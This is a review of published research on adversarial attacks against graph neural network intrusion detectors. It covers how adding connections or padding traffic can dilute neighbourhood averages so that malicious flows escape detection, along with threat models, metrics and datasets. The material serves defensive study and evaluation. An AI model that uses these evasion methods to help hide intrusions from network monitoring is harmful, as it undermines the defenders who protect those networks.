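# Adversarial attacks on graph neural network intrusion detectors

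## What is a graph neural network intrusion detector?

A network intrusion detection system is software that monitors the traffic on a computer network and raises an alert when some of it looks like an attack. Many such systems use signatures, which are written descriptions of known attacks. These systems detect the attacks described, usually with few false alarms, but do much worse on new attacks or variants of old ones. Other systems use a machine learning model, which learns from recorded traffic what attacks or ordinary traffic look like and classifies new traffic accordingly.

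A graph neural network (GNN) intrusion detector represents network traffic as a graph, a set of nodes joined by edges, and classifies the nodes or edges with a GNN, which computes its description of each node partly from the node's neighbours. It uses the neighbours because many attacks are hard to recognise one connection at a time. *E-GraphSAGE* (Lo, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) gives as examples botnets (groups of hijacked machines under one controller), port scans spread over many machines, and DNS amplification, in which an attacker gets name servers to flood a victim with replies. A single connection in a port scan is often just a brief, failed attempt to reach a service, which is also common in ordinary traffic.

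An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's input or training data that causes wrong outputs. If a detector uses the surrounding traffic to classify a connection, an attacker can alter that traffic as well as the connection itself. Venturi, Stabili and Marchetti (2024), in *Problem space structural adversarial attacks for Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found only three earlier studies of adversarial attacks on graph-based detectors, all limited to changes in traffic statistics.

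### From packets to an alert

Lo and colleagues give the example of a machine at the IP address 172.26.185.48 exchanging data with a server at 192.168.1.152. The data travel in packets, and each packet carries the IP address and port number of both machines. The port number identifies which program on a machine the packet belongs to. Here the server's port is 80, the usual one for web traffic, and the other machine's is 52962.

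In the setup Venturi and colleagues describe, a border router passes the network's packets to a flow exporter. The exporter condenses the packets of each communication into a flow record, which holds the two endpoints, the duration, packet and byte counts, and similar statistics. A graph generator builds a graph from each batch of flow records. The graph neural network then computes an embedding for each node or edge, a vector that summarises its features and surroundings. Some designs also use hierarchical pooling, which shrinks the graph in stages by merging or dropping nodes before classification. A classifier turns each embedding into a score, and a score past a chosen threshold triggers an alert for an analyst.

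Because the graph is built from traffic, an attacker who can send traffic can add to the graph without access to the exporter, the generator or the detector, though real networks limit what the attacker can add.

New addresses and ports appear on a network all the time, so a usable detector has to handle endpoints that were not in its training data. Models that can do this are called "inductive". Venturi and colleagues tested only inductive models for this reason.

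### Flow graphs and line graphs

Researchers build the graph in two main ways. Suppose the exporter has produced four flow records among five endpoints, A to E:

| Flow record | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B |
| 2 | A | C |
| 3 | A | D |
| 4 | E | D |

In a flow graph, the endpoints are the nodes and the flow records are the edges. The table gives five nodes and four edges, with edges from A to B, C and D, and from E to D. The detector finds attacks by classifying the edges.

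In a line graph, the flow records are the nodes, so the detector finds attacks by classifying nodes. Two records are linked when they share an endpoint. Records 1, 2 and 3 share endpoint A, so each is linked to the other two. Records 3 and 4 share endpoint D, which adds the fourth and last link.

Most graph neural networks accept features only on nodes, but traffic statistics describe the communication between two endpoints. Converting to a line graph solves this by making each flow record a node, and it preserves the information about which flows share an endpoint. But the line graph can be very large, because an endpoint with k flow records produces k(k − 1)/2 links, which is 3 for endpoint A above and 499,500 for a server with a thousand records.

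Detectors also differ in what counts as an endpoint. Lo and colleagues use the combination of address and port, so a machine that opens many ports appears as many nodes. Results stated per node therefore describe pairs of address and port rather than computers. For example, 13,755 of the 216,225 nodes count as compromised in the test graph that Venturi and colleagues built for the Neris botnet, but these are not 13,755 infected computers.

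### How message passing works

In message passing, the neural network updates a node's representation using those of its neighbours. E-GraphSAGE, which Lo and colleagues built for networks of connected devices, is the usual example of a graph neural network intrusion detector. It adapts GraphSAGE, an earlier general-purpose model, to data whose features are attached to the edges.

Every node starts with the same vector, all ones, because flow data contain no features for the endpoints themselves. For each node v, the computation then goes as follows:

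1. Average the feature vectors e of the flow records at v: m(v) = (e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ) / n.
2. Join this average to the node's current vector h(v), multiply by a matrix W of weights learned in training, and set negative results to zero: new h(v) = ReLU(W · join(h(v), m(v))).
3. After the last round, represent the edge between u and v by joining the two node vectors: z(u, v) = join(h(u), h(v)).

Lo and colleagues run the first two steps twice, with separate weights each time. Each node then has 128 numbers and each edge has 256. A final layer converts each edge's 256 numbers into a probability for each class.

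Under these formulas, a flow record's own statistics enter its embedding only through the averages at its two endpoints, where they are mixed with the statistics of every other record there. Two flow records between the same pair of endpoints therefore get identical embeddings, however much their byte counts differ. LineGraphSAGE, Venturi and colleagues' name for the original GraphSAGE running on a line graph, instead starts each node with the statistics of its own flow record and appends the neighbours' average, so the record's own features stay separate from the neighbours' in the calculation.

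The formula for the E-GraphSAGE update differs slightly between papers. In *Anomal-E* (Caville, Lo and colleagues, 2022), it averages the neighbouring nodes' vectors as well as the edge features, which lets a second round bring in information from two steps away. The original paper's formula averages only the edge features, although Lo and colleagues describe their two-round model as reaching two steps too.

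### What one added neighbour does

Neighbouring records can help a detector interpret an ambiguous one. Suppose a feature runs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 typical of some attack and 0.1 typical of ordinary traffic. A flow record at 0.5 is ambiguous on its own. If its source has three other records at 0.9, the average for that source is (0.5 + 3 × 0.9)/4 = 0.8. If the other three are at 0.1, the average is 0.2. The designers of these detectors want context to separate records with identical statistics in this way. Context also reduces the effect of tampering with one record. Lowering the 0.5 to 0.1 in the suspicious case moves the average only from 0.8 to 0.7.

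Now leave the attack's records untouched and add an innocuous one, at 0.1, next to them:

| Records at the node, all at 0.9 | Average before | Average after adding one record at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| 99 | 0.9 | 0.892 |

Adding a record with value x to n records whose average is m moves the average by (x − m)/(n + 1), so the average moves most at nodes with few connections. Galli, Venturi and colleagues (2026) also describe such nodes as structurally more vulnerable in *Defending Network Intrusion Detection Systems Based on Graph Neural Networks*, and build a defence around them.

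An attacker can therefore exploit the same averaging that makes context useful. The malicious records keep their statistics and the attack still works, but their embeddings move towards those of ordinary traffic. Experiments are needed to show how well this works in practice, because a real detector has dozens of features and learned weights, and a shifted average may or may not move an edge across the boundary between "attack" and "benign". The toy example also shows that plain averaging passes on the mix of traffic around an endpoint but loses its volume, since one record at 0.9 has the same mean as ninety-nine records at 0.9.

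### Learning from labels, or learning what is normal

E-GraphSAGE and LineGraphSAGE are supervised, so they learn from flow records labelled benign or attack. E-GraphSAGE classifies the edges of a flow graph, and LineGraphSAGE classifies the nodes of a line graph. Venturi and colleagues trained a separate binary classifier for each type of attack in their data, and Galli and colleagues use an ensemble of the same kind. Supervised training is difficult because real network traffic rarely has labels, as Caville and colleagues point out, and because nobody can supply labelled examples of an attack that has not happened yet.

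Other detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it. *Are We There Yet?* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared five of them, including VGRNN, EULER, ARGUS and Anomal-E. VGRNN, EULER and ARGUS estimate how likely each connection is. They divide time into windows and build a graph, or snapshot, of who contacted whom in each window. They use the earlier snapshots to compute a vector for every node, then use two nodes' vectors to compute the likelihood of an edge between those nodes.

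VGRNN uses the simplest form of this idea. Hajiramezanali, Hasanzadeh and colleagues introduced it in *Variational Graph Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) to predict links in any changing graph, and tested it on data such as email, social and citation networks. Researchers later applied it to intrusion data. To score a link, VGRNN multiplies the two nodes' vectors number by number, adds up the products, and uses the sigmoid function to convert the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. A sum of 2 gives a probability of about 0.88, and a sum of −2 gives about 0.12.

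*Euler* (King and Huang, 2023) applies the same scoring rule to security. It runs a graph neural network on each snapshot and a recurrent network across the snapshots, and it raises an alert when the likelihood of an observed edge falls below a threshold. It is designed to detect lateral movement, the stage of a break-in at which an intruder who already controls one machine spreads to others, often with stolen credentials. Any one login may look ordinary. In King and Huang's example, Bob's computer contacts a shared drive only after Bob has logged in. When the computer later makes the same connection, it is suspicious only because Bob has not logged in first.

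*Understanding and Bridging the Gap* (Xu, Shu and Li, 2024) presents ARGUS, which also works on snapshots. It uses edge features, which EULER lacks. It is also trained directly for high precision, because a model can predict links well and still be poor at picking out attacks.

Anomal-E trains a one-layer E-GraphSAGE, without labels, to distinguish the real flow graph from a copy with shuffled edge features. A standard outlier-detection algorithm then flags flow records whose embeddings lie apart from the rest, rather than estimating each edge's likelihood. Caville and colleagues trained Anomal-E on clean traffic and, separately, on traffic containing 4% attacks. On one dataset, the version using an algorithm called isolation forest caught 69% of attack records after clean training and 99% after mixed training. On the other dataset, clean training worked better.

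An attacker evades a supervised detector if the malicious connection's embedding falls on the benign side of the learned boundary. Evading a detector such as EULER instead requires a connection that looks likely at the time it occurs.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An evasion attack alters the data that a trained detector has to classify, while a poisoning attack alters the data from which a detector learns. The US standards institute NIST distinguishes the two in its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Some research papers use "poisoning" for feature changes made after training, but these are evasion attacks because they leave the detector's learned weights unchanged.

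Attacks also differ in what they change. A feature attack alters the statistics of flow records but leaves the graph's connections as they are, while a structural attack adds or removes nodes or edges. In the four-record example, padding record 1 with extra bytes is a feature attack, and opening a new connection from A to E is a structural attack. The new connection adds one edge to the flow graph. In the line graph, it adds one node with four links, because the new record shares A with records 1, 2 and 3 and E with record 4.

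Attackers also differ in what they know:

- A white-box attacker knows the detector fully, including its weights.
- A grey-box attacker knows part of it, such as the type of model or some of the features.
- A black-box attacker knows the detector only through its outputs, or not at all. Such an attacker may train a surrogate model to imitate the detector, and try out changes on that.

Researchers use these labels loosely. Venturi and colleagues call their attacker grey-box, but it knows little more than that a GNN intrusion detector is present, which statistics such detectors generally use, and some of the network's endpoints. The grey-box attacker in Galli and colleagues' study cannot even observe the detector's predictions, so many readers would call it black-box. Wang and colleagues, by contrast, tested their detectors against simulated white-box attacks. A high success rate means something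 different in each setting, and white-box results are best read as an estimate of what a very well-informed attacker could do.

### Measuring a detector

Each item that a detector classifies falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are malicious items that it flags, and false negatives (FN) are malicious items that it misses. False positives (FP) are benign items that it flags, and true negatives (TN) are benign items that it lets pass. The usual measures follow from these counts:

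- Detection rate, also called recall or true positive rate: TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious items flagged.
- Precision: TP / (TP + FP), the share of alerts that are correct.
- False positive rate, or false alarm rate: FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign items flagged.
- F1: 2 × precision × detection rate / (precision + detection rate), a single figure that is high only when both parts are high.

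Precision depends heavily on how rare attacks are. A detector with a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% has a precision of 0.95/(0.95 + 0.10), or about 90%, when there are ten benign records for every malicious one, the ratio that Venturi and colleagues and Galli and colleagues used. With ten thousand benign records for every malicious one, its precision falls to 0.95/(0.95 + 100), or just under 1%. The second ratio is closer to that of real company networks, where King and Huang put the anomalous share of all interactions at a fraction of a percent.

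Wang and colleagues saw this when they tested detectors on traffic from a large company with simulated attacks added. In the scenario modelled on the hacking group Sandworm, ARGUS had a detection rate of 100% and a false positive rate of 23%. It correctly flagged 528 attack events and wrongly flagged 1,529,202 normal ones, or nearly 2,900 false alarms for each correct detection. Precision also depends on the unit counted. ARGUS merges all events between two machines in a time window into one edge. Its precision was 1% over edges, but works out to about 0.03% over events.

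A detector can also have a high overall score but fail on particular attacks. Lo and colleagues tested E-GraphSAGE, with no adversary interfering, on a version of one dataset reduced to a few simple traffic statistics. Its detection rate was 99.85% when it only separated attacks from benign traffic. When it classified records by attack type, it identified none of the denial-of-service or cross-site scripting records correctly.

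In studies of evasion, the most useful figure is usually the drop in detection rate from clean to altered traffic. This drop reflects only missed attacks. An attacker could bury analysts in false alarms without lowering the detection rate, and that damage would show up in precision and the false positive rate. In detectors that use a threshold, moving it trades missed attacks for false alarms. Wang and colleagues found that EULER and ARGUS set their thresholds from a random sample of the data, so their detection rates can vary from run to run. Studies of these detectors therefore often report average precision or the area under the curve (AUC), which summarise performance over all thresholds.

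### The datasets

Four public datasets carry most of this research:

- CTU-13 consists of thirteen recordings of traffic from a medium-sized network, each with one botnet variant running among ordinary activity.
- ToN-IoT comes from a laboratory network of connected devices at UNSW Canberra in Australia and covers many types of attack, which make up 96% of its flow records before any resampling.
- LANL holds 58 days of logs from Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States, including staged break-ins by a red team, a group hired to play the intruder.
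- OpTC, from the US defence research agency DARPA, holds about a week of logs from roughly a thousand machines, with normal use and simulated attacks.

The two types of detector also tend to be tested on different datasets. Venturi et al. and Galli et al. attacked supervised detectors on CTU-13 and ToN-IoT, while LANL and OpTC are the standard test datasets for EULER and ARGUS. Wang et al. rejected ToN-IoT and several similar datasets because they either contain too much attack traffic or mix it with normal traffic so that no clean period is left for training. They also could not run Anomal-E on LANL or OpTC, because those logs lack the per-connection statistics it needs. Success rates against E-GraphSAGE and EULER therefore usually come from different networks, attacks and units of counting, so comparing them gives little indication of which detector is easier to fool.

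## What can an attacker on the network change?

An intruder who controls a computer decides what it sends, but other equipment turns that traffic into flow records. In the threat model of Venturi and colleagues, the attacker has compromised at least one machine inside a company network and wants to continue some malicious activity, such as scanning for other machines, without setting off alerts. The attacker can send any traffic from the compromised machines but has no access to the flow exporter, the graph generator or the detector.

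*Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues, 2021) gives the general reasons for these limits. The detector is one of the best protected parts of a network, and an ordinary infected machine normally cannot reach it. An intruder who took over the detector could get past the defences directly and would have little reason to fool a model.

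### Why additions count as realistic and deletions do not

Venturi and colleagues list five ways to change a flow graph:

| Change | What it requires | Realistic? |
|---|---|---|
| Add an edge | Making a new connection | Yes |
| Add a node | Contacting an endpoint that is not yet in the graph | Yes |
| Delete an edge | Removing a flow record | No |
| Delete a node | Removing every flow record at an endpoint | No |
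| Rewire | Removing one flow record and adding another | No |

An attacker can easily add to the graph because the exporter records whatever passes through the router, and a single packet is enough to produce a flow record. Adding a node always means adding an edge too, since a new endpoint enters the graph only through a flow record that includes it. In the four-record example from the previous section, if A contacts a new endpoint F, the flow graph gains one node and one edge. The line graph gains one node, with links to records 1, 2 and 3.

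After a connection passes the router, its record is on equipment the attacker does not control. Deleting the record would require access to the exporter or the graph generator, which the threat model rules out. The threat model also rules out rewiring, because rewiring an edge means deleting it and adding another.

This argument is convincing for flow records made by a router, but it has two weak points. The first is that attackers choose which connections to make. An intruder who scans fewer machines leaves fewer edges in the graph without deleting anything. Venturi and colleagues hold the original malicious traffic fixed and vary only what the attacker adds, so their experiments do not cover this case. However, a smaller scan also finds less, so it is arguably a different attack rather than a disguised version of the same one.

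Some detectors work from host logs rather than router records, and an intruder who controls a machine may be able to tamper with the logs it keeps. *SoK* (2026), a survey of detectors that use host logs, notes that most of them simply assume that tampering doesn't happen. Deleted or back-dated records can invalidate conclusions about the order of events, although other evidence sometimes supplies the missing information. For these detectors, the claim that an attacker can't delete records needs a separate argument.

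Zhan, Zhou and Haddadi (2025) tested edge removal in *REAL-IoT* and found that it had little effect. They consider added nodes the more realistic threat.

### Four constraints on a real attack

An attack also has to work outside the researcher's spreadsheet. Venturi and colleagues take their requirements from Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, which deals mainly with malicious Android apps. The difficulty is the same in both fields: the model classifies a list of numbers, but the attacker can change only the app or the traffic from which software computes those numbers. There are four constraints:

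- **Available transformations** are the changes that the attacker is able to make. Pierazzi and colleagues only added code to their malicious apps and removed none, much as Venturi and colleagues only add connections.
- **Preserved function** means that the malicious activity must still work. Venturi and colleagues regard added connections as meeting this condition automatically, because the original malicious traffic stays as it was.
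- **Plausibility** means that the result must look realistic to a person who inspects it.
- **Robustness to preprocessing** means that the change must survive any automatic filtering that happens before the model runs.

Of the four, plausibility has the least evidence. Venturi and colleagues created their extra traffic by copying flow records from the datasets and changing the endpoints, without sending anything over a network. To add a benign connection to an existing endpoint, they replaced only the source of a benign record with a compromised endpoint, so the destination had exchanged such traffic with another machine at least once. To add a benign connection to a new node, they replaced the destination too, and assumed that the new endpoint was a server that would answer. To add a malicious connection, they gave a malicious record a destination from an unrelated benign record. The record's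 statistics still include the original target's replies, but the new destination might have replied differently or not at all. The benign connections to existing endpoints are therefore the most plausible.

Venturi and colleagues did not test attacks that forge the address of an uncompromised machine, because common network protections stop them. They think new nodes are much harder to filter out during preprocessing. A graph generator that ignored all outside addresses would hide intrusions that come from outside the network, and it is hard to know in advance which ports a network will use.

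### Limits on traffic statistics

The same constraints apply to feature attacks, but keeping the malicious activity working is harder because the attacker alters the malicious traffic itself. For instance, changing a record's destination sends the attack to the wrong machine. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (elShehaby and Matrawy, 2023) gives the example of SQL injection, in which an attacker sends commands to a database through an input such as a web form. Altering the contents of the packets that carry those commands will most likely disable the attack.

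The statistics in a flow record also depend on one another. Suppose a record shows 10 packets, 1,000 bytes and a duration of 2 seconds. The average packet is then 100 bytes and the rate is 500 bytes per second. If the total doubles to 2,000 bytes and nothing else about the traffic changes, the average rises to 200 and the rate to 1,000. A researcher who edits only the total in a table creates a record that no exporter could produce. Pierazzi and colleagues call such unavoidable extra changes "side-effect features", and write the features of the altered object as

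x + δ + η

where x stands for the original features, δ for the intended change and η for the side effects. In the example, δ is the extra 1,000 bytes, and η is the rise in the average and the rate. Side effects can push the model's score in either direction, so they may help the attacker or spoil the attack.

An attacker cannot produce some values at all. Apruzzese and colleagues point out that a TCP packet cannot exceed 64 kilobytes and that some exporters cap the duration of a flow. Other values depend on the machine the attacker is communicating with, which determines how much data it sends back and how quickly.

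elShehaby and Matrawy (2024), in *A Novel Perturb-ability Score*, estimated how many features these limits protect. They scored each feature from 0 to 1 on five questions, including whether it identifies an endpoint or protocol, how many other features it is correlated with, and whether the attacker can influence it. The overall score is the fifth root of the product of the five answers, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. They applied it to two public datasets:

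| Dataset | Features | Score of zero | In between | Easy to change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSW-NB15 | 47 | 25 (53%) | 4 (9%) | 18 (38%) |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 | 88 | 38 (43%) | 19 (22%) | 31 (35%) |

By this count, an attacker can easily change slightly more than a third of the features. The exact shares depend on thresholds that elShehaby and Matrawy chose by judgement and encourage others to adjust. Their scoring also fits feature attacks better than structural ones, because they generally assume an attacker can't change statistics that span several flow records. An embedding in a graph neural network also spans several records, but an attacker can shift it by adding traffic.

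These limits affect how to interpret experiments that edit feature values directly. Pierazzi and colleagues proved that a real attack can exist only if some permitted change to the features would fool the model, so a detector that no permitted change can fool is safe from that kind of attack. But even when a permitted change does fool the model, there may be no real traffic that produces it.

### Evasion and alarm fatigue

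Mouzaoui, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Problem Space-constrained Adversarial Attacks*, also let the attacker only add connections, but they consider a second goal besides evasion, which is to cause so many false alarms that analysts stop trusting the detector ("alarm fatigue"). Their work so far covers only this second goal. In their preliminary experiment, a few dozen added connections raised the number of false alarms. They leave evasion for later and mention that it might require a "replacement strategy" as well as additions, but they don't explain how an attacker would carry it out.

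Venturi and colleagues also note that malicious connections to uncompromised machines could cause false alarms by making the ordinary traffic there look malicious. But they measured only the detection rate under attack, so their results may understate the damage from these added connections. An attacker who tries to cause alarm fatigue also risks prompting someone to investigate the burst of alarms.

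The two groups also apply the constraints differently. Mouzaoui and colleagues leave plausibility and robustness to preprocessing out of scope, but they require each new connection to be consistent with its protocol. A TCP connection, for instance, needs a record with suitable reply packets. They criticise Venturi and colleagues for adding edges at random, which may break such rules. However, Mouzaoui and colleagues have not finished defining normal traffic, and for now they also reuse records from a dataset and assume these were valid in the original network.

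### How much the attacker has to know

The larger difference is in what the two attackers know. Apruzzese and colleagues assess how realistic several kinds of knowledge and access are, which gives a rough standard for comparison:

| | Venturi and colleagues | Mouzaoui and colleagues | Assessment by Apruzzese and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Guesses the common ones | Knows them from the graph | Partial knowledge is realistic |
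| Model | Assumes it is a graph neural network | Knows its type and can compute its error | Knowledge of its internals is unlikely |
| Feedback | None | Can evaluate any trial connection | Difficult to get, and limited |
| Network | Knows some endpoints | Has the whole flow graph | Not assessed |

Apruzzese and colleagues consider the most realistic attacker to be someone who alters real traffic with partial knowledge of the features and no feedback. The attacker in Venturi and colleagues' study is close to this. The two papers share an author, Marchetti, so their agreement is not independent. But elShehaby and Matrawy, who belong to a different group and are sceptical of most evasion research, also list random or blind changes to traffic among the few approaches that might work in practice.

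The simulated benign connections come from the test data, so the attacker in effect needs a supply of traffic that is normal for that network. The threat model leaves out this requirement, but it is modest, since an intruder can watch what a compromised machine ordinarily sends.

Mouzaoui and colleagues assume the attacker knows much more. Their attacker controls one endpoint and can listen to traffic there, which is realistic enough, but also has the complete graph and can calculate how much each possible new connection would increase the detector's error. They call this a grey-box attack, although it is close to white-box. They describe the assumed knowledge as "extensive" and plan to reduce it.

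Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *GIANT*, make the opposite criticism, that many studies oversimplify the adversary by relying on randomness. Both criticisms are fair. Random additions show what an attacker can do with almost no knowledge of the detector, but a capable intruder might do better. The attack by Mouzaoui and colleagues is more useful as an estimate of the worst case.

### What the other defences would do

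Neither study tests whether a company's other defences would detect the added traffic. Apruzzese and colleagues stress that organisations use several layers of defence, and that a burst of unusual traffic can set off even simple statistical alarms. Each added connection gives those defences another chance to detect the intruder, and a malicious one may match a known signature. Mouzaoui and colleagues list the effect of their attack on signature-based and statistical detectors as an open question. Until someone answers it, a malicious record that the graph neural network misses in these experiments cannot be counted as an undetected intrusion.

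The layout of the network also limits which connections an attacker can add to the graph. Venturi and colleagues let compromised machines contact random destinations, and they assume that one central router handles every machine's traffic. But many company networks use firewalls to restrict which machines can communicate. In many real networks, traffic between neighbouring machines also never reaches the border router, so adding a connection between them would produce no flow record and leave the graph unchanged.

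Both studies also attack a detector that stays the same. elShehaby and Matrawy (2023) found that regular retraining on recent data can weaken evasion attacks even when the training data contain no adversarial examples. Their experiments used gradient-based attacks, so it is unclear whether retraining would also help against attacks that add connections.

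## Do altered traffic features fool these detectors?

An attacker can disguise malicious traffic without adding connections, for example by padding packets with junk data or sending them more slowly. Published tests of such feature attacks seem to contradict each other. *Hierarchical Adversarial Attacks Against Graph-Neural-Network-Based IoT Network Intrusion Detection System* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2021) reported an attack that cut the precision of two graph neural networks by more than 30%. *Unveiling the potential of Graph Neural Networks for robust Intrusion Detection* (Pujol-Perich, Suárez-Varela and colleagues, 2021) tested changes to packet sizes and timing and found no loss in the graph model's performance, while conventional models lost up to 50% of their F1. Venturi and colleagues later got a similar result when they changed more features by larger amounts.

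### An attack that uses a surrogate model

Zhou and colleagues assume a black-box attacker. According to Venturi and colleagues, the attacker trains a surrogate model, also a graph neural network, on packets intercepted from the network. Changes that fool the surrogate may also fool the real detector, because models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes, a property called transferability.

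The attacker uses the surrogate to choose which features to change and at which nodes. To choose the features, Zhou and colleagues compute a saliency map, which measures how strongly each input feature affects the model's output. If raising one feature by 0.01 moves the score by 0.05, and raising another by the same amount moves it by 0.001, the first has fifty times the saliency. Targeting high-saliency features lets the attack work with small changes and a limited budget.

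Zhou and colleagues use a random walk with restart to help choose which nodes to target. The walk steps repeatedly from a node to a random neighbour and sometimes jumps back to where it began, so it spends more time at nodes closely connected to the start. In the four-record flow graph from the first section, a walk that starts at A and jumps back half the time spends about 64% of its time at A, 12% at D, 11% each at B and C, and 3% at E. Zhou and colleagues combine this structural information with the change in the model's overall error, and give priority to the nodes that look most vulnerable. The word "hierarchical" in the title refers to this ranking, not to hierarchical pooling.

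Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on two models, using the open dataset UNSW-SOSR2019, and compared it with three baseline methods. One model was a graph convolutional network (GCN), a standard model that averages over each node's neighbours. The other was JK-Net, which combines the results of several rounds of message passing. Precision fell by more than 30% in both models. Venturi and colleagues give the largest drop as 0.85 to 0.5.

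That is a large loss, but precision does not measure how many attacks got through. Suppose a detector raises 100 alerts, of which 85 are correct. Its precision falls to 0.5 if 70 of those 85 attacks evade it and the 15 false alarms remain. Its precision also falls to 0.5 if it catches all 85 attacks but raises 85 false alarms, even though none of the attacks evaded it.

### Fixed changes to size, timing and volume

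Pujol-Perich and colleagues built a graph with a node for each host and each flow record, and linked every record to its source and destination hosts. Record nodes start with the flow's statistics. Host nodes all start with the same vector of ones, so the model cannot memorise addresses. After eight rounds of message passing, a record's embedding can include information from records up to four shared hosts away. The model then labels each record as benign or as one of 11 attack types.

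The experiments used about 895,000 records for training and 224,000 for testing, all from CIC-IDS2017, a public dataset that mixes attacks with ordinary traffic. On unaltered traffic, the graph model had a weighted F1 of 0.99, an average over the classes in which common classes count for more. Two methods based on decision trees, random forest and ID3, did about as well. The other two conventional models, a plain neural network and AdaBoost, did poorly even on unaltered traffic, with AdaBoost scoring zero on 10 of the 11 attack types.

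Pujol-Perich and colleagues increased the packet size of the attack records by up to 200 bytes in one experiment and lengthened the gaps between packets by up to two seconds in another. The graph model's score did not drop in either experiment, while the conventional models' scores fell by up to 50%. Only the drops for random forest and ID3 are informative, because the other two conventional models barely worked before the changes. The score is a weighted average, so it can hide failures on rare attack types, which could become undetectable with almost no effect on it.

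Venturi and colleagues tested E-GraphSAGE, LineGraphSAGE and a random forest against a set of changes from earlier research that had evaded random forests. The changes add fixed amounts to a malicious record's duration, incoming bytes, outgoing bytes and total packets, alone and in every combination. The 15 combinations and nine step sizes, from 1 to 1,024, give 135 variants for each type of attack.

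On CTU-13, the random forest's average detection rate fell to about 0.1 at the largest step. The averages for E-GraphSAGE and LineGraphSAGE started at 0.93 and 0.92 and fell only slightly, and only under the largest changes. On ToN-IoT, the random forest's detection rate fell less, and the graph models' rates did not fall. Venturi and colleagues also cite a host-based detector built on GraphSAGE, whose share of missed attacks rose only from 4% to 7% under a feature attack.

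### Is the graph the reason?

Pujol-Perich and colleagues attribute their model's robustness to the structure of attacks. In a distributed denial-of-service attack, many machines connect to one target, whatever the packet size. A model that recognises this pattern of connections should therefore be hard to fool by changing packet sizes.

The idea is plausible, but these models' use of averages complicates it. Pujol-Perich and colleagues' model averages the messages that arrive at each host. The average does not reflect how many records went into it, so the model cannot directly count connections, and a large number of connections is what marks this type of attack. The model can still use the mix of records around a host, and it treats source and destination hosts differently. Under E-GraphSAGE's original formula, the graph determines only which records go into each average.

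Averaging dilutes a change to a single record, as the first section showed, but in both studies the researchers altered all the malicious records. If four records at a node all fall by 0.4, their average also falls by 0.4. Benign records at the same endpoints may still dilute the change, although many endpoints have few records of any kind. The test graph for the Neris botnet, for example, has only about 1.5 malicious records for each compromised node.

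LineGraphSAGE's results are another reason to doubt that dilution explains everything. The model keeps a record's own statistics separate from the neighbours' average, so changes to those statistics should affect it more than they affect E-GraphSAGE. However, Venturi and colleagues found no meaningful difference between the two models under feature attacks.

The graph models may also rely on features that the researchers did not alter, or place little weight on traffic statistics. Zhao and Hassan (2026), in *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that these statistics look almost identical for attack and benign traffic. Changing them would have little effect on a detector that learns little from them. But that argument is hard to reconcile with the results on CIC-IDS2017, where random forest and ID3 scored about as well as the graph model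 using only the statistics.

Some detectors, such as EULER and VGRNN, are unaffected by changes to a record's byte count. They use only the identities of the hosts that communicate, as Zhao and Hassan's comparison of their designs shows.

Neither Pujol-Perich and colleagues nor Venturi and colleagues compared their graph model with a copy that gets the same records without the connections between them. So their results show that particular graph models withstood particular changes, but don't establish whether the graph was the cause.

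### How both results can be right

The studies differ in almost every choice that affects the outcome:

| Study | How it chose the changes | What it changed | Result for graph models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Saliency on a surrogate graph neural network | Important features at nodes ranked as vulnerable | Precision down by more than 30% |
| Pujol-Perich and colleagues | Fixed increases | Packet size or timing of attack records | Weighted F1 unchanged |
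| Venturi and colleagues | Fixed increases that had evaded random forests | Up to four statistics of malicious records | Detection rate almost unchanged |

The most important difference is probably the model that each attack targets. Zhou and colleagues fitted their changes to a graph neural network. Venturi and colleagues used changes that had already worked against random forests, so the random forest's poor result is unsurprising, and the comparison favours any model that makes different mistakes. The same 135 variants might also have failed against a conventional neural network that uses no graph.

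Zhou and colleagues' attacker also needs more than the one in Venturi and colleagues' test, because training a useful surrogate takes a good supply of intercepted traffic. Adding a fixed number of bytes, as Venturi and colleagues did, requires no knowledge of the detector.

Zhou and colleagues attack the nodes where a change should do the most damage. A real intruder controls only the machines already compromised, and changing these may do less damage. The loss of more than 30% may therefore depend on access that an intruder would not have. Venturi and colleagues also criticize attacks that assume such access, and they alter only malicious records.

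The studies also differ in how realistic their altered traffic is. According to Venturi and colleagues, only the earlier test by Pujol-Perich and colleagues is limited to changes that keep the malicious activity working, and Zhou and colleagues do not check whether their changes do so. Venturi and colleagues' own feature test is not fully realistic either, because two of the 15 combinations add packets without adding any bytes. Every packet has a header, which normally counts towards the bytes in a flow record, so real traffic would not produce such records. Some of the random forest's failures may therefore come from inputs that it would never receive.

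Some conventional models still detect most attacks after traffic features are altered. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (Zaro, 2026) tested two models based on decision trees, a random forest and XGBoost, on a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. The attacks changed only the 42 of 82 features that an attacker could plausibly control, such as the size and timing of outgoing packets. Even at the largest budget, in an attack that used the detectors' own scores as feedback, the random forest detected 99.8% of attack records and XGBoost 99.3%.

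Differences in the size of the changes and in the task may explain why Pujol-Perich and colleagues saw such large losses in similar models. Zaro's largest realistic budget allows a typical feature to roughly double, and the stress test allows a factor of about five, whereas adding two seconds to a 10-millisecond gap multiplies it by about 200. Zaro's detectors only separate attacks from benign traffic, but those of Pujol-Perich and colleagues also identify the type of attack. Mistaking one type for another lowers a detector's F1 even though it still raises an alert. The advantage of graph models may therefore be smaller than the 50% figure suggests, at least against modest changes and when the task is only to raise an alert.

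### Newer attacks with optimised features

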